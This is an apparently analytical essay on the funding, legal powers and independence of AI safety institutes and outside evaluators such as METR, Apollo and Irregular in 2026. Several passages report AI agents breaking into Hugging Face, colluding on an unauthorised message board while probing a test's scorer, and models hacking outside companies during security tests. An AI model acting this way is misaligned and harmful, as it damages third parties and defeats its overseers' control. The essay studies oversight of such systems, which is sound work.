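Ministers had their own reasons to want a larger institute. It gives Britain a role in an industry led by American and Chinese companies, and ministers publicize its work. In April 2026 the security minister said in the *Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026* (2026) that "our world leading AI Security Institute" had tested Anthropic's Mythos model. Narayan told the BBC that the political choice was between being passive about AI and actively shaping it. Spending more on an existing institute is one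 of the quicker ways to look active, and developers object to it less than they would to a law.

Industry also asked for the money. The trade association techUK requested more funding for the institute in its submission before the Budget, and its *Budget Bytes* (2026) called the £120 million "a welcome win". Industry has reasons to support the institute, which can't fine anyone or block a release, and whose tests make British AI look more trustworthy at the taxpayer's expense. Security firms quoted in ITPro's *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026) also praised the package, and some may hope for contracts from other parts of it.

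However, lobbyists tend to claim credit for decisions that a government would have made anyway. techUK also asked for a tax credit for investment in open-source AI and for financial help for smaller firms adopting AI, but got neither. It seems to have succeeded mostly where ministers already agreed with it.

The incidents of 2026 best explain the timing of the Treasury's package. In October 2025 the government planned to keep the institute much as it was. Over the next year, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and one hacked an Australian government website. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that governments and companies around the world took websites offline on 22 October 2026, after AI helped to find critical flaws in the programming language PHP. In Britain 32 government services went down temporarily. The Treasury announced its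 package two days later. It must have planned most of it before the shutdowns, but the summer's break-ins had already given it reason to.

The incidents probably strengthened the other explanations too. techUK's submission dates from September, after the break-in at Hugging Face, and ministers who wanted to look active now had an audience. Congress behaved similarly after 2001, but the sums here are much smaller, and the institute could point to measurements of a growing danger. Hacking ability was rising quickly even on the institute's low-budget tests, so it may well have needed more money in 2026 than in 2025. If so, it needed much of the extra money before the summer, while the official plan was still to spend £60 million a year until 2030.

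## The US standards centre and the EU AI Office

In October 2026, British ministers promised their institute another £120 million. At the time, its American counterpart was getting $10 million a year from Congress and had just been renamed for the second time. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to have developers fined, which neither the British nor the American body can do.

### One US centre, three names

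The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a part of the Commerce Department that develops measurements and voluntary standards and doesn't regulate companies. Congress gave the institute $10 million in 2024 but never passed a law establishing it. Critics objected that it therefore lacked proper authority. Without such a law, a new administration could also change the institute without asking Congress.

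In June 2025, the Trump administration turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST (2025) told its staff that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, was making the change "under the direction of President Trump". In its announcement, quoted in ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*, the Commerce Department complained that officials had used "censorship and regulations" under "the guise of national security". The new name omitted "safety", but much of the work continued. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI rules, welcomed the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission, according to MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

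The third name came from an executive order that Trump signed on 29 September 2026, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). In it, he told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications. Within two weeks, news agencies were calling CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is still the same centre within NIST and studies the same subject, because "super intelligence" for now has the same legal definition that "artificial intelligence" had, according to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*.

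NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists six duties for the centre. It helps industry write voluntary standards and tests developers' models, under voluntary agreements, for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It compares American models with those of adversaries, looks for back doors in foreign ones, and coordinates testing with other agencies. Its last duty is to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". That could put it in conflict with the EU AI Office, which enforces regulation that many American officials consider burdensome.

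### Little money and less influence

For fiscal 2025, the Biden administration asked Congress for nearly $50 million more to expand AI work at NIST, including the institute's. Congress didn't provide the money, and the centre's yearly appropriation was still $10 million in 2026.

Two articles give different ratios between the American centre's funding and the UK institute's, mostly because they count different money. An Associated Press story from November 2026, published in La Nación as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, says the American centre gets about an eighth of the British institute's funding. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, written in the summer, says the British institute has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. Transformer counts $15 million for the American centre by adding half of a two-year, $10 million loan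 from a government technology fund to the $10 million from Congress. Six times $15 million is $90 million, and eight times $10 million is $80 million, so the two articles roughly agree on the British budget.

Some members of Congress have tried to get the centre more money. A draft bill by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would authorise $100 million for it. In June 2026, other legislators hoped to add a similar amount to a smaller bill, but a House rule limited them to $20 million. That bill would also write the centre's duties into law. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that with $20 million the centre could do "a little bit better, and a little bit more" than it does now.

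OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. A developer might want this because it takes safety seriously, or because it would rather deal with one federal tester than many state regulators. The centre can't block a release, so a developer has little to fear from it.

The centre's staff include some of the strongest technical people in Washington, such as Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning language models. But the centre was only marginally involved when the administration restricted exports of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in 2026. It seems to have tested the model days before the restrictions, and its director, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. The decision came out of an argument between presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, and Transformer concludes that the centre's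 tests had little influence on it.

Transformer also notes that the safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable mention several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the American centre. The British institute may have had more people and time. But the American centre could also have reported vulnerabilities privately, so the documents are a poor measure of what it found.

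### Fewer published findings

The centre has had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. Fall replaced him and resigned a few months later. Since then the head of NIST has also been the centre's acting director.

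In May 2026 the Commerce Department took down a web page about the centre's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models, and by August members of Congress were asking why.

The Associated Press slightly overstates the change when it says that the centre has stopped publishing its research. NIST has since released the centre's guidance, under the new name, on how to prepare for incidents during training and testing. The main loss is public information about particular American models. In late 2024 the institute and its British counterpart published joint tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The model assessments in the centre's recent listed work cover two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2.

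In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to a report by The Information, summarised by Reuters in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official said coordination with the Commerce Department had been difficult. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

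Critics worry that the White House will soften findings to please the industry. Others think the centre might gain influence and money by working more closely with the president's advisers. Both could happen, since the advisers who listen to the centre's findings could also decide which ones the public sees. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports that the president's new Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials that coordinates AI policy, was still considering in October how the government could check companies' safety claims for itself. Its conclusions could lead to the centre doing this work, which would greatly expand its role, or to private auditors doing it instead.

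### The EU AI Office

The EU AI Office has a stronger legal position than the US centre. The European Commission, the EU's executive, created it in early 2024 within its department for digital policy. The EU's AI Act then gave the Commission power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and the Office carries out that enforcement. A new commissioner can change the Office's priorities, but only the EU's legislators can remove the duties in the Act.

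Since August 2025, these rules have required developers to document their models, and those with the most capable models to also assess and reduce serious risks. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, test a model itself, order a developer to change or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of the developer's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

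In May 2024 the Commission said the Office would employ more than 140 people. In 2025 it gave the number as more than 125. The Office was therefore perhaps 15 people short of the plan, a modest gap for a new public body that needs rare technical skills. The 140 was the Commission's own plan, so the shortfall doesn't measure the difference between what the Office requested and what it received.

Some members of the European Parliament have called for more staff at the AI Office. They are partly its sponsors, since Parliament and the member states' governments must jointly approve the EU budget. But the Commission decides how to divide most of its staff between departments, so members can't assign more people to test AI models. The members also helped write the AI Act and would be embarrassed if nobody could enforce it, so their demands aren't independent evidence of need.

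The total also overstates the Office's size as a safety unit, because some of its staff promote AI research, robotics and the use of AI in public services. The table compares the three public units.

| Unit | Staff | Main duties | Power over developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| US centre | Less than a third of the UK institute's (mid-2026) | Test American and foreign models; help write voluntary standards; oppose foreign regulation | None; developers volunteer |
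| EU AI Office | More than 125 (2025); more than 140 planned (2024) | Enforce the rules for general-purpose models; promote AI research and use | Information, tests, changes, withdrawal and fines (since August 2026) |
| UK institute | More than 100 technical staff (2025–26) | Test models; research risks and safeguards | None; developers volunteer |

The EU AI Office could have several times the American centre's staff and still be further from what its duties require, though staff numbers alone would suggest that the American centre has the greatest shortage. The Office has to oversee every general-purpose model on the European market, and a developer facing a billion-euro fine will hire many lawyers to challenge its findings. The American centre's work is voluntary, so it can drop a test when it is busy. Nobody has published an estimate of how many people the Office's duties require.

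### Obedience or self-preservation

There is little evidence that the American centre changed its name to save itself by dropping an unpopular word. The 2026 order applied to the whole executive branch, and ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* reports that the Pentagon renamed its AI office too. NIST said it was updating its language "as directed". The order has no penalty for agencies that ignore it, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). But Trump has called people who still say "artificial intelligence" the enemy, so a small centre that had already lost a director in four days had good reason to comply.

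The 2025 change was more specific to the centre, but it also came from the commerce secretary. Voters had elected a president who disliked AI regulation, and civil servants are supposed to carry out an elected government's lawful instructions even when they disagree.

Staff could still have been obeying instructions and protecting themselves at the same time. They might accept a new name because they wanted to keep testing or because they wanted to keep their jobs. Telling these motives apart would require knowing whether managers went further than their instructions, for example by dropping an awkward test before anyone asked them to. There is no such case in the public record, and the centre continued testing frontier models under its new name.

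Changing the words does the public very little harm, but withholding test results can do much more, because other people could have used them to protect themselves. But the administration seems to have made the decision to withhold them too.

The EU Office has kept its name, and its duties under the AI Act have changed less than the Commission's tone. The Commission emphasised trust and fundamental rights when it promoted the Act, but by 2025 its leaders were talking much more about competitiveness and simpler rules. American officials and technology companies had attacked the Act, and the heads of more than 40 European companies had asked for a two-year pause.

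The Office adapted to this mostly in how it planned to enforce the rules. In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that developers can follow to show they comply. The Commission said that for the first year the Office would treat signatories that didn't yet follow all of the code as acting in good faith. This could be a concession to the companies' complaints, but it is also a normal way to introduce complicated rules, and the Commission had no power to fine these developers during that year anyway.

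### Leaver's minimal squawk model

In *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (2009), the economist Clare Leaver suggests why a public office might do too little. The officials in her model want to serve the public, but they also want to look competent, because their reappointment or next job depends on it. They sometimes have to decide how to treat a company without being sure of the facts. A company treated too harshly complains publicly and exposes the mistake, but one treated too leniently has no reason to complain, so the mistake probably stays hidden. An official who wants to avoid criticism will therefore be lenient too often, even without taking bribes or hoping for a job at the company.

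Leaver tested this on the state commissions that regulate electricity prices in the United States. A commission can start a rate review, which may lead to lower prices if a utility's costs have fallen. The utility won't complain if the commission leaves prices too high. Leaver expected commissioners with longer terms to worry less about reappointment and to be more willing to upset the utility. She found that longer terms were associated with more rate reviews and lower household electricity bills.

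This also helped her distinguish her explanation from capture, in which officials favour a company because they expect something in return. She found lower bills in states with longer terms. If capture were the main problem, shorter terms should have helped, because companies would have less time to build a relationship with each commissioner. States with longer terms may differ in other ways that affect prices, so the evidence supports her model but doesn't prove that longer terms caused the lower bills.

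The reasoning is easy to adapt to AI. Suppose an office has tested a model and puts the probability that it is dangerous at q. If the office lets a dangerous model through, the public loses 10. If it demands a fix for a safe one, the delay costs the public 2. An official who cares only about the public should demand a fix when

10q > 2(1 − q),

which means when q is above one in six, or about 17 percent.

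Now suppose the official also loses 10 if the company complains about a needless demand, and 100 if people find out that the office let a dangerous model through. The probability that they find out is v. The official now demands a fix when

(10 + 100v)q > (2 + 10)(1 − q).

| Chance that people find out about a missed danger (v) | Official demands a fix if the probability of danger is above |
|---|---|
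| 0% | 55% |
| 5% | 44% |
| 50% | 17% |
| 90% | 11% |

Fear of blame can make an office do too little or too much, depending on which of its mistakes people are likely to notice. If missed dangers stay hidden, the official demands fixes only when the model is more likely than not to be dangerous. If a missed danger has a 50 percent chance of coming to light, the fear of missing one and the fear of demanding needless fixes happen to balance, and the official decides correctly. At 90 percent, the official demands too many fixes, much as American officials demanded too much security after 2001.

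The example also shows that publishing test results makes leniency riskier for officials. If a model causes harm after an office has published its assessment, anyone can see what the office missed.

A frontier developer can probably complain more effectively than an electricity company, because accountants can check an electricity company's costs, but outsiders often can't tell whether an AI model was dangerous. A developer could therefore damage an official's reputation by complaining about a demand that was justified.

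### Too little or too much?

Niskanen's theory that bureaus maximise their budgets describes the American centre poorly. The centre's managers may want a much larger budget, but its appropriation hasn't grown since 2024, although AI models have become much more capable. The public requests for more money came from legislators, a developer and the previous administration.

Leaver's model explains the centre's behaviour better than the reasons for it. The centre publishes little that could annoy an American developer, and its recent public assessments are of Chinese models, whose developers have little political support in Washington. But in Leaver's model, officials choose to be lenient because they fear complaints. In this case, the administration stopped the publications, and the centre's staff may have wanted to continue. The administration hasn't explained its decision, but it may have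 been worried about complaints from developers or about giving useful information to attackers.

Congress could apply Leaver's findings by giving the centre's director a long fixed term and making it hard for the White House to remove them. The smaller bill would at least give the centre a legal basis. Without such protection, more money could pay for better tests whose results nobody outside the government sees.

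The EU Office is a better test of Leaver's model, because it can now punish developers and they have strong reason to complain. Its permanent officials are harder to remove than an American director, which should make them bolder. But many of its technical specialists have temporary contracts and may later want to work for the companies they investigate.

The Office's enforcement powers were only a few months old in late 2026, and an investigation of a frontier model could easily take longer, so a lack of fines would not yet be evidence that the Office is timid. The closest equivalent to Leaver's rate reviews would be the investigations the Office starts without waiting for an accident or a complaint. If it starts few of them and its technical staff have time to spare, its officials are probably afraid of the developers. If its staff are fully occupied and it still has serious cases it can't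 investigate, the members of Parliament who want more posts are probably right.

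## Outside evaluators and the people who pay them

The EU AI Office pays METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, for advice on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI. METR also evaluates models for the companies that build them. No minister or chief executive has the power to rename or close it, but it needs funding to pay its staff and developers' permission to see their models.

### Money and access

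Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik set out resource dependence theory in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978). They argued that an organisation depends more on a supplier the more important the resource is, the more freely the supplier can decide who gets it, and the harder it is to find elsewhere. An organisation that depends heavily on one supplier tends to do what that supplier wants.

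If developers pay an evaluator, it should tend to be lenient, because a developer that dislikes a report can hire someone else next time. If donors who fear AI pay the evaluator, it should tend to stress danger, because a run of reassuring reports might persuade them to fund something else. Either bias could arise without anyone lying, because funders may choose people who already agree with them.

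A donor-funded evaluator can still depend on developers for access. If METR had ten equal donors, losing one would cut its income by a tenth, and it could look for a replacement. But if Anthropic shut METR out, nobody else could supply Anthropic's unreleased models. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that evaluators may soften their conclusions to protect this access. Some of them work at METR or Apollo Research, another evaluator, so they know the pressure first-hand.

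### METR, Apollo and Irregular

METR relies mainly on donations, including money from the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts and the UK's AI Security Institute. It has not accepted funding from AI companies, but it uses "significant free tokens" from them. METR's head, Barnes, says in the fundraising post *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that several developers also gave METR free access for research when it was not evaluating anything for them.

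METR refuses donations made by employees of frontier developers or at their direction, and promises to disclose any conflicts of interest it can't remove. But investors can have a larger stake than employees. One of METR's funders is the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021.

Apollo specialises in testing whether models deceive people. It received about $1.5 million in start-up money from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy in 2023. Irregular, which worked with the UK institute on token limits, has paying customers and raised $80 million from investors in 2025.

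| | METR | Apollo Research | Irregular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Nonprofit | Nonprofit (January 2026) | Company with outside investors |
| Known sources of money | Donations, plus a small EU contract | Philanthropic grants | Investors and customers |
| What developers provide | Free tokens and access, no payment | Access, tools and compute (OpenAI pilot, November 2026) | Fees and access |

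Irregular therefore seems the most likely to be too lenient, while METR and Apollo seem more likely to overstate risks. But all three need developers to cooperate, so METR and Apollo could also be too lenient.

### A few large donors

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, estimated in late 2024 that more than half of philanthropic money for AI safety came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Good Ventures gave the money through Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. The estimate excludes government and company spending, so Coefficient's share of all safety funding is much smaller.

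Epoch AI measures progress in AI. Its *Our funding* lists a single grant of $22.7 million from Coefficient in October 2026, and about $34.6 million since March 2025. Funding from a developer has also caused problems for Epoch. OpenAI paid for its mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath, and many of the mathematicians who wrote problems for it learned this only after OpenAI had used the benchmark to advertise a new model.

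When one donor supplies so much of the money, applicants will try to guess what it wants. Evaluators who share a funder may also share its blind spots and repeat its mistakes. METR doesn't name Coefficient among its donors, but the two are connected through Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR and used to work at Coefficient when it was called Open Philanthropy.

Still, Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic, so it is too simple to describe these donors as people who gain from alarm. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, much of which is in the company's shares. If a lot of this money goes to AI safety, evaluators could come to depend on the share price of a company they evaluate. METR's rule against employees' donations protects it from the most direct form of this dependence, but also means refusing what may become the largest source of money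 in its field.

### Developers' money in a public fund

Public bodies take developers' money too. The UK's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, which makes grants to outside researchers who study how to keep AI systems under control. Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic were among its backers when it began in July 2025. In February 2026, OpenAI promised £5.6 million, about a fifth of the £27 million then available.

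This would be more worrying if OpenAI paid for the institute's tests of OpenAI's models. The money goes to researchers elsewhere, and OpenAI said it would pay for projects that the institute had already vetted. But the institute's staff now have a programme that would shrink if OpenAI left, just as the biosecurity lab would shrink without its model credits. The institute could reduce the problem by asking developers to commit several years of funding in advance, so that they couldn't withdraw it after a bad test result.

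### METR's record

If METR were stressing danger to please donors, it would rarely report that a risk is small. In 2025 it tested AI tools with 16 experienced software developers and found that the tools made them 19 percent slower, although the developers thought they had worked faster. The opposite result would have been more useful for alarming donors about the speed of AI progress.

METR has also agreed with a developer that a risk was low. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) accepted Anthropic's conclusion that two Claude models were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by sabotaging people's work. That agreement could also reflect leniency, but in May 2026 METR found that a later Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion (METR, 2026). METR objected, among other things, that a staff survey had a small sample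 and that accurate answers to such questions are hard to get.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without human permission, contains better evidence of leniency. METR let any company withdraw without the public finding out. It had a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. METR attributed some of these choices to its need for good relationships with the companies. It stood by its conclusions, and the companies had no right to approve the final report. But readers can't tell how many unflattering claims METR left out, or whether it invited only these four companies.

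In August 2026 METR published its investigation of how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. These findings were embarrassing for OpenAI, but METR also judged that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked, which is less frightening than some other motives. METR takes no compensation for its risk assessments, but OpenAI controlled the evidence. The investigation is also a fairly easy test of METR's independence, because OpenAI had already admitted the break-in and would have looked worse if it had blocked an outside report.

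### How fast is Anthropic moving?

METR's autumn review of Anthropic is harder to interpret. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up the company's own work on AI, using internal benchmark scores, compute figures, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. According to extracts in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, scores on Anthropic's combined index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that capabilities were improving about twice as fast, but it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

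Donors worried about AI would find this result important, but METR's researchers don't seem to have been looking for it. One researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15 to 30 percent this year. The result was also not obviously bad for Anthropic, which was about to sell its shares, because a company whose products improve twice as fast as before may attract investors as well as worry them. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. The headline finding is therefore weak evidence of whether METR favors its donors or Anthropic.

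A second report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), was less welcome. It agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but concluded that they had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that Anthropic had told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number, so Anthropic's public statement was misleading even if it was technically right.

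METR published that criticism, which is some evidence against leniency. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. That worry is reasonable, but a company with something to hide would give the same explanation. The public can't see the redacted evidence, so it has to trust METR's judgement of it.

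News reports differed slightly on METR's role. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* says METR "was contracted", which may suggest that Anthropic paid for the review. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* says Anthropic invited METR, and that METR does not accept compensation for its work.

### Irregular's misconfigured test

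Irregular's best-known failure was an accident. In August 2026 Meta disclosed that its Muse model had hacked another company during a security test run by Irregular. Meta blamed a misconfiguration that had let the model reach the internet. In September Google reported that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May, also during a security test. Gemini guessed passwords in one case and found credentials in a public repository in the other two. KTVU named Irregular only in the Meta case.

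The attack by Meta's model on an outsider suggests that the evaluator was careless rather than lenient, since an evaluator trying to please Meta would be unlikely to let that happen. Fees may indirectly encourage carelessness if customers want quick, cheap results, but the taxpayer-funded UK institute had a similar accident. METR (2026) reported that, by the end of August, an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders.

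Payment by developers may be worse for openness than for accuracy, because a firm that sells confidential tests can't easily announce its customer's accident, even if it thinks the public should know. The UK institute and METR published accounts of their own incidents, and METR's included a stolen key for using AI models. Meta and Google, not a testing firm, announced what their models had done, and Google did so about four months later, after The Wall Street Journal had asked.

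### Evaluators inside the building

In September 2026 Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with access similar to that of employees, and Altman promised the same at OpenAI. METR had wanted firmer arrangements with developers for years. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it described its earlier work with them as informal and said it had no formal commitments on access.

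Six METR employees now have office space, hardware and access to internal systems at Anthropic, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings. METR can publicly challenge a redaction without revealing what it covers. SecureBio, which reviews biological risks, has less access and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

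Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR takes no fee, so its six people meet the financial part of this test, but its donors are paying for work inside a company that could easily afford it. The six meet the operational part less easily, because Anthropic supplies their computers and desks. Accenture, another of Anthropic's evaluators, is harder to reconcile with the rule because it has had a large partnership with Anthropic since December 2025 to sell services based on Claude.

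OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of what Altman promised. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether training encouraged models to work against their developers and whether anyone would notice if they did. OpenAI can remove confidential information from Apollo's reports, but it can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

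That last condition could matter a lot, because employees often know about problems that no document records, and OpenAI had recently fired its main contact with METR. But a rumour from one unhappy employee should not go into a report unchecked. Reuters also describes METR's proposal that developers allow private interviews with staff. These interviews would help evaluators learn about undocumented problems without making them much more likely to report unchecked rumours.

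Goodfire sells tools for looking inside AI models and will use its own platform for this work, so it may want OpenAI as a customer. Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, is also a small investor in Goodfire. Disclosure helps, but there are so few capable evaluators that it may be impossible to find one with no connection to any developer.

Developers still choose their evaluators, so an evaluator that wants to be chosen again next year has an incentive to please the developer. Changing who pays would not by itself remove that incentive.

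### A trial with pollution auditors

Unusually good evidence about this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where the most polluting factories must have an outside auditor measure their emissions. Normally, each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system and published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

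The researchers randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. Half kept the old system for two years. For the other half, the researchers made several changes at once. They assigned each factory an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool, high enough to cover a proper audit. Independent engineers then repeated some of the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their measurements were closer to the engineers'.

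Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, while the independent measurements showed that 59 percent did. Many false readings were just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Some auditors worked in both systems at the same time and reported more honestly in the new one, so incompetence does not explain the old results.

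The factories' emissions also fell by about 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group, mostly because the worst polluters cut theirs. Presumably they expected the regulator to act on an honest report, since it could close a factory that broke the limits badly.

The trial can't show how much random assignment, the new source of money and the checks each contributed to the improvement, because factories got all three together. It is still strong evidence for the first prediction. When a company chooses and pays its auditors, leniency can be so common that the reports are nearly useless.

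### How far this carries over to AI

Some AI tests can be checked by repeating them, just as an engineer can return to a factory and measure the same chimney again. The UK institute could repeat a fifth of another evaluator's attempts to get round a model's safeguards, and pay more to evaluators whose results it can reproduce. But there is no standard way to measure whether a model might one day escape human control. Cotra (2026), writing in her own name in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the science does not yet justify talk of "verifying" and "auditing". Companies don't yet make safety claims precise enough for an auditor to confirm or refute.

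Small numbers also weaken the checks. Suppose a regulator repeats 20 percent of tests, chosen at random, and an evaluator falsifies n of its reports. The chance of catching at least one is

1 − 0.8ⁿ.

If a regulator rechecks a random 20 percent of reports, the chance of rechecking at least one false report is 89 percent when there are ten, but only 49 percent when there are three. Gujarat's pollution audits covered hundreds of factories. There are perhaps half a dozen frontier AI developers, and an evaluator may publish only a few major reports a year, so AI regulators would probably have to check every important result that can be repeated.

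Random assignment is harder for the same reason. If only two organisations can do a difficult evaluation and one has a conflict of interest, only one is left to assign. The law also required the factories to admit an auditor, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI can end their arrangements with evaluators. The factories also faced a regulator that could penalise them. The EU AI Office could play that role for AI companies, but no American body can yet.

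The trial provides no direct evidence about evaluators whose donors want alarming results. A central pool should help with them too, as long as the people running it don't prefer one result over another.

### Proposals for paying auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose something closer to the Gujarat system. Outside auditors with access to internal information would check developers' safety claims and look at the whole company instead of one model at a time. They define four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice, and at the highest an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. They don't think the top two levels are feasible yet.

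One proposal would protect auditors' independence by requiring them to disclose financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry. Standard contracts would make it harder for developers to shop for a friendly auditor. The proposal also calls for a body like the one that oversees accounting firms in the United States, which would audit the auditors and could revoke their accreditation.

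They are much less definite about how auditors should be paid. They say that companies paying their own auditors creates a significant risk of "rubber stamping", and list other sources of funding, such as insurers, a pool run by a regulator, customers in high-risk industries, or a levy on the industry. They don't choose between these because there is little evidence on how well each works.

A levy would be easy to afford. At Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, about $67 billion a year, a levy of 0.05 percent would raise roughly $34 million. That would pay for 67 evaluators at $500,000 each, more than METR's whole staff when Brundage and colleagues were writing. Finding 67 qualified people would be harder. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full time on this kind of safety evaluation, and their proposed waiting periods would make recruitment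 harder still.

They are more optimistic about insurers, who lose money if they misjudge a risk. This incentive works for ordinary losses but less well for catastrophes, because an insurer pays only up to the limit of its policy. If an audit lowers the chance of a $100 billion disaster by one in 10,000, the public's expected gain is $10 million. An insurer whose policy stops at $1 billion saves only $100,000 in expected claims, so it would buy far less auditing than the public needs.

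A regulator's pool avoids this problem, but whoever controls it may want particular findings. The US government has already stopped its own centre from publishing assessments of models. An industry body could be just as unwilling to pay for awkward results. Drawing money from several funders, including some with no stake in AI companies, seems safer than relying on one.

None of these payment models would have prevented Anthropic's redactions, because METR wasn't taking Anthropic's money. METR needs a right to see the evidence and a rule about what a developer may hide. According to WPXI, Amodei asked in November for laws requiring evaluators inside the companies, as well as tests by government agencies or by outside organisations those agencies license. Such laws could let an evaluator publish a harsh report without worrying about whether the developer would invite it back, although a licensed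 evaluator would have to worry about keeping its licence.

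## How a budget-holder can test a safety unit's request

Even an evaluator with full access can only tell a board or ministry how dangerous a model seems. The board or ministry still has to decide how much to spend on addressing the danger, often on the advice of the unit that wants the money. It can do some of the arithmetic itself and ask other people to check the numbers it can't judge.

### A request for $2 billion

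In a hypothetical example, a developer spends $10 billion a year on compute, and its safety unit asks to monitor everything the developer's models do, which would add 20 percent, or $2 billion a year. A real request would probably be smaller, because OpenAI's estimate of roughly 20 percent applied only to the inference compute it monitored. OpenAI also noted that the overhead varied substantially between workloads.

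The unit estimates that one serious incident would cost $20 billion. Under the break-even formula from homeland security, monitoring must lower the yearly probability of an incident by 10 percentage points (2/20) to justify its cost. The table repeats the calculation for losses of $2 billion and $200 billion.

| Loss from one incident | Incidents monitoring must avert | Incidents without monitoring, if it stops half |
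|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | 1 a year | 2 a year |
| $20 billion | 1 in 10 years | 1 in 5 years |
| $200 billion | 1 in 100 years | 1 in 50 years |

A board that believed the first row would almost certainly refuse, and one that believed the last would probably agree, although the monitoring is the same in both. The board can check the cost against its computing bills, but the incident hasn't happened, so the figure for the loss is usually the unit's own estimate.

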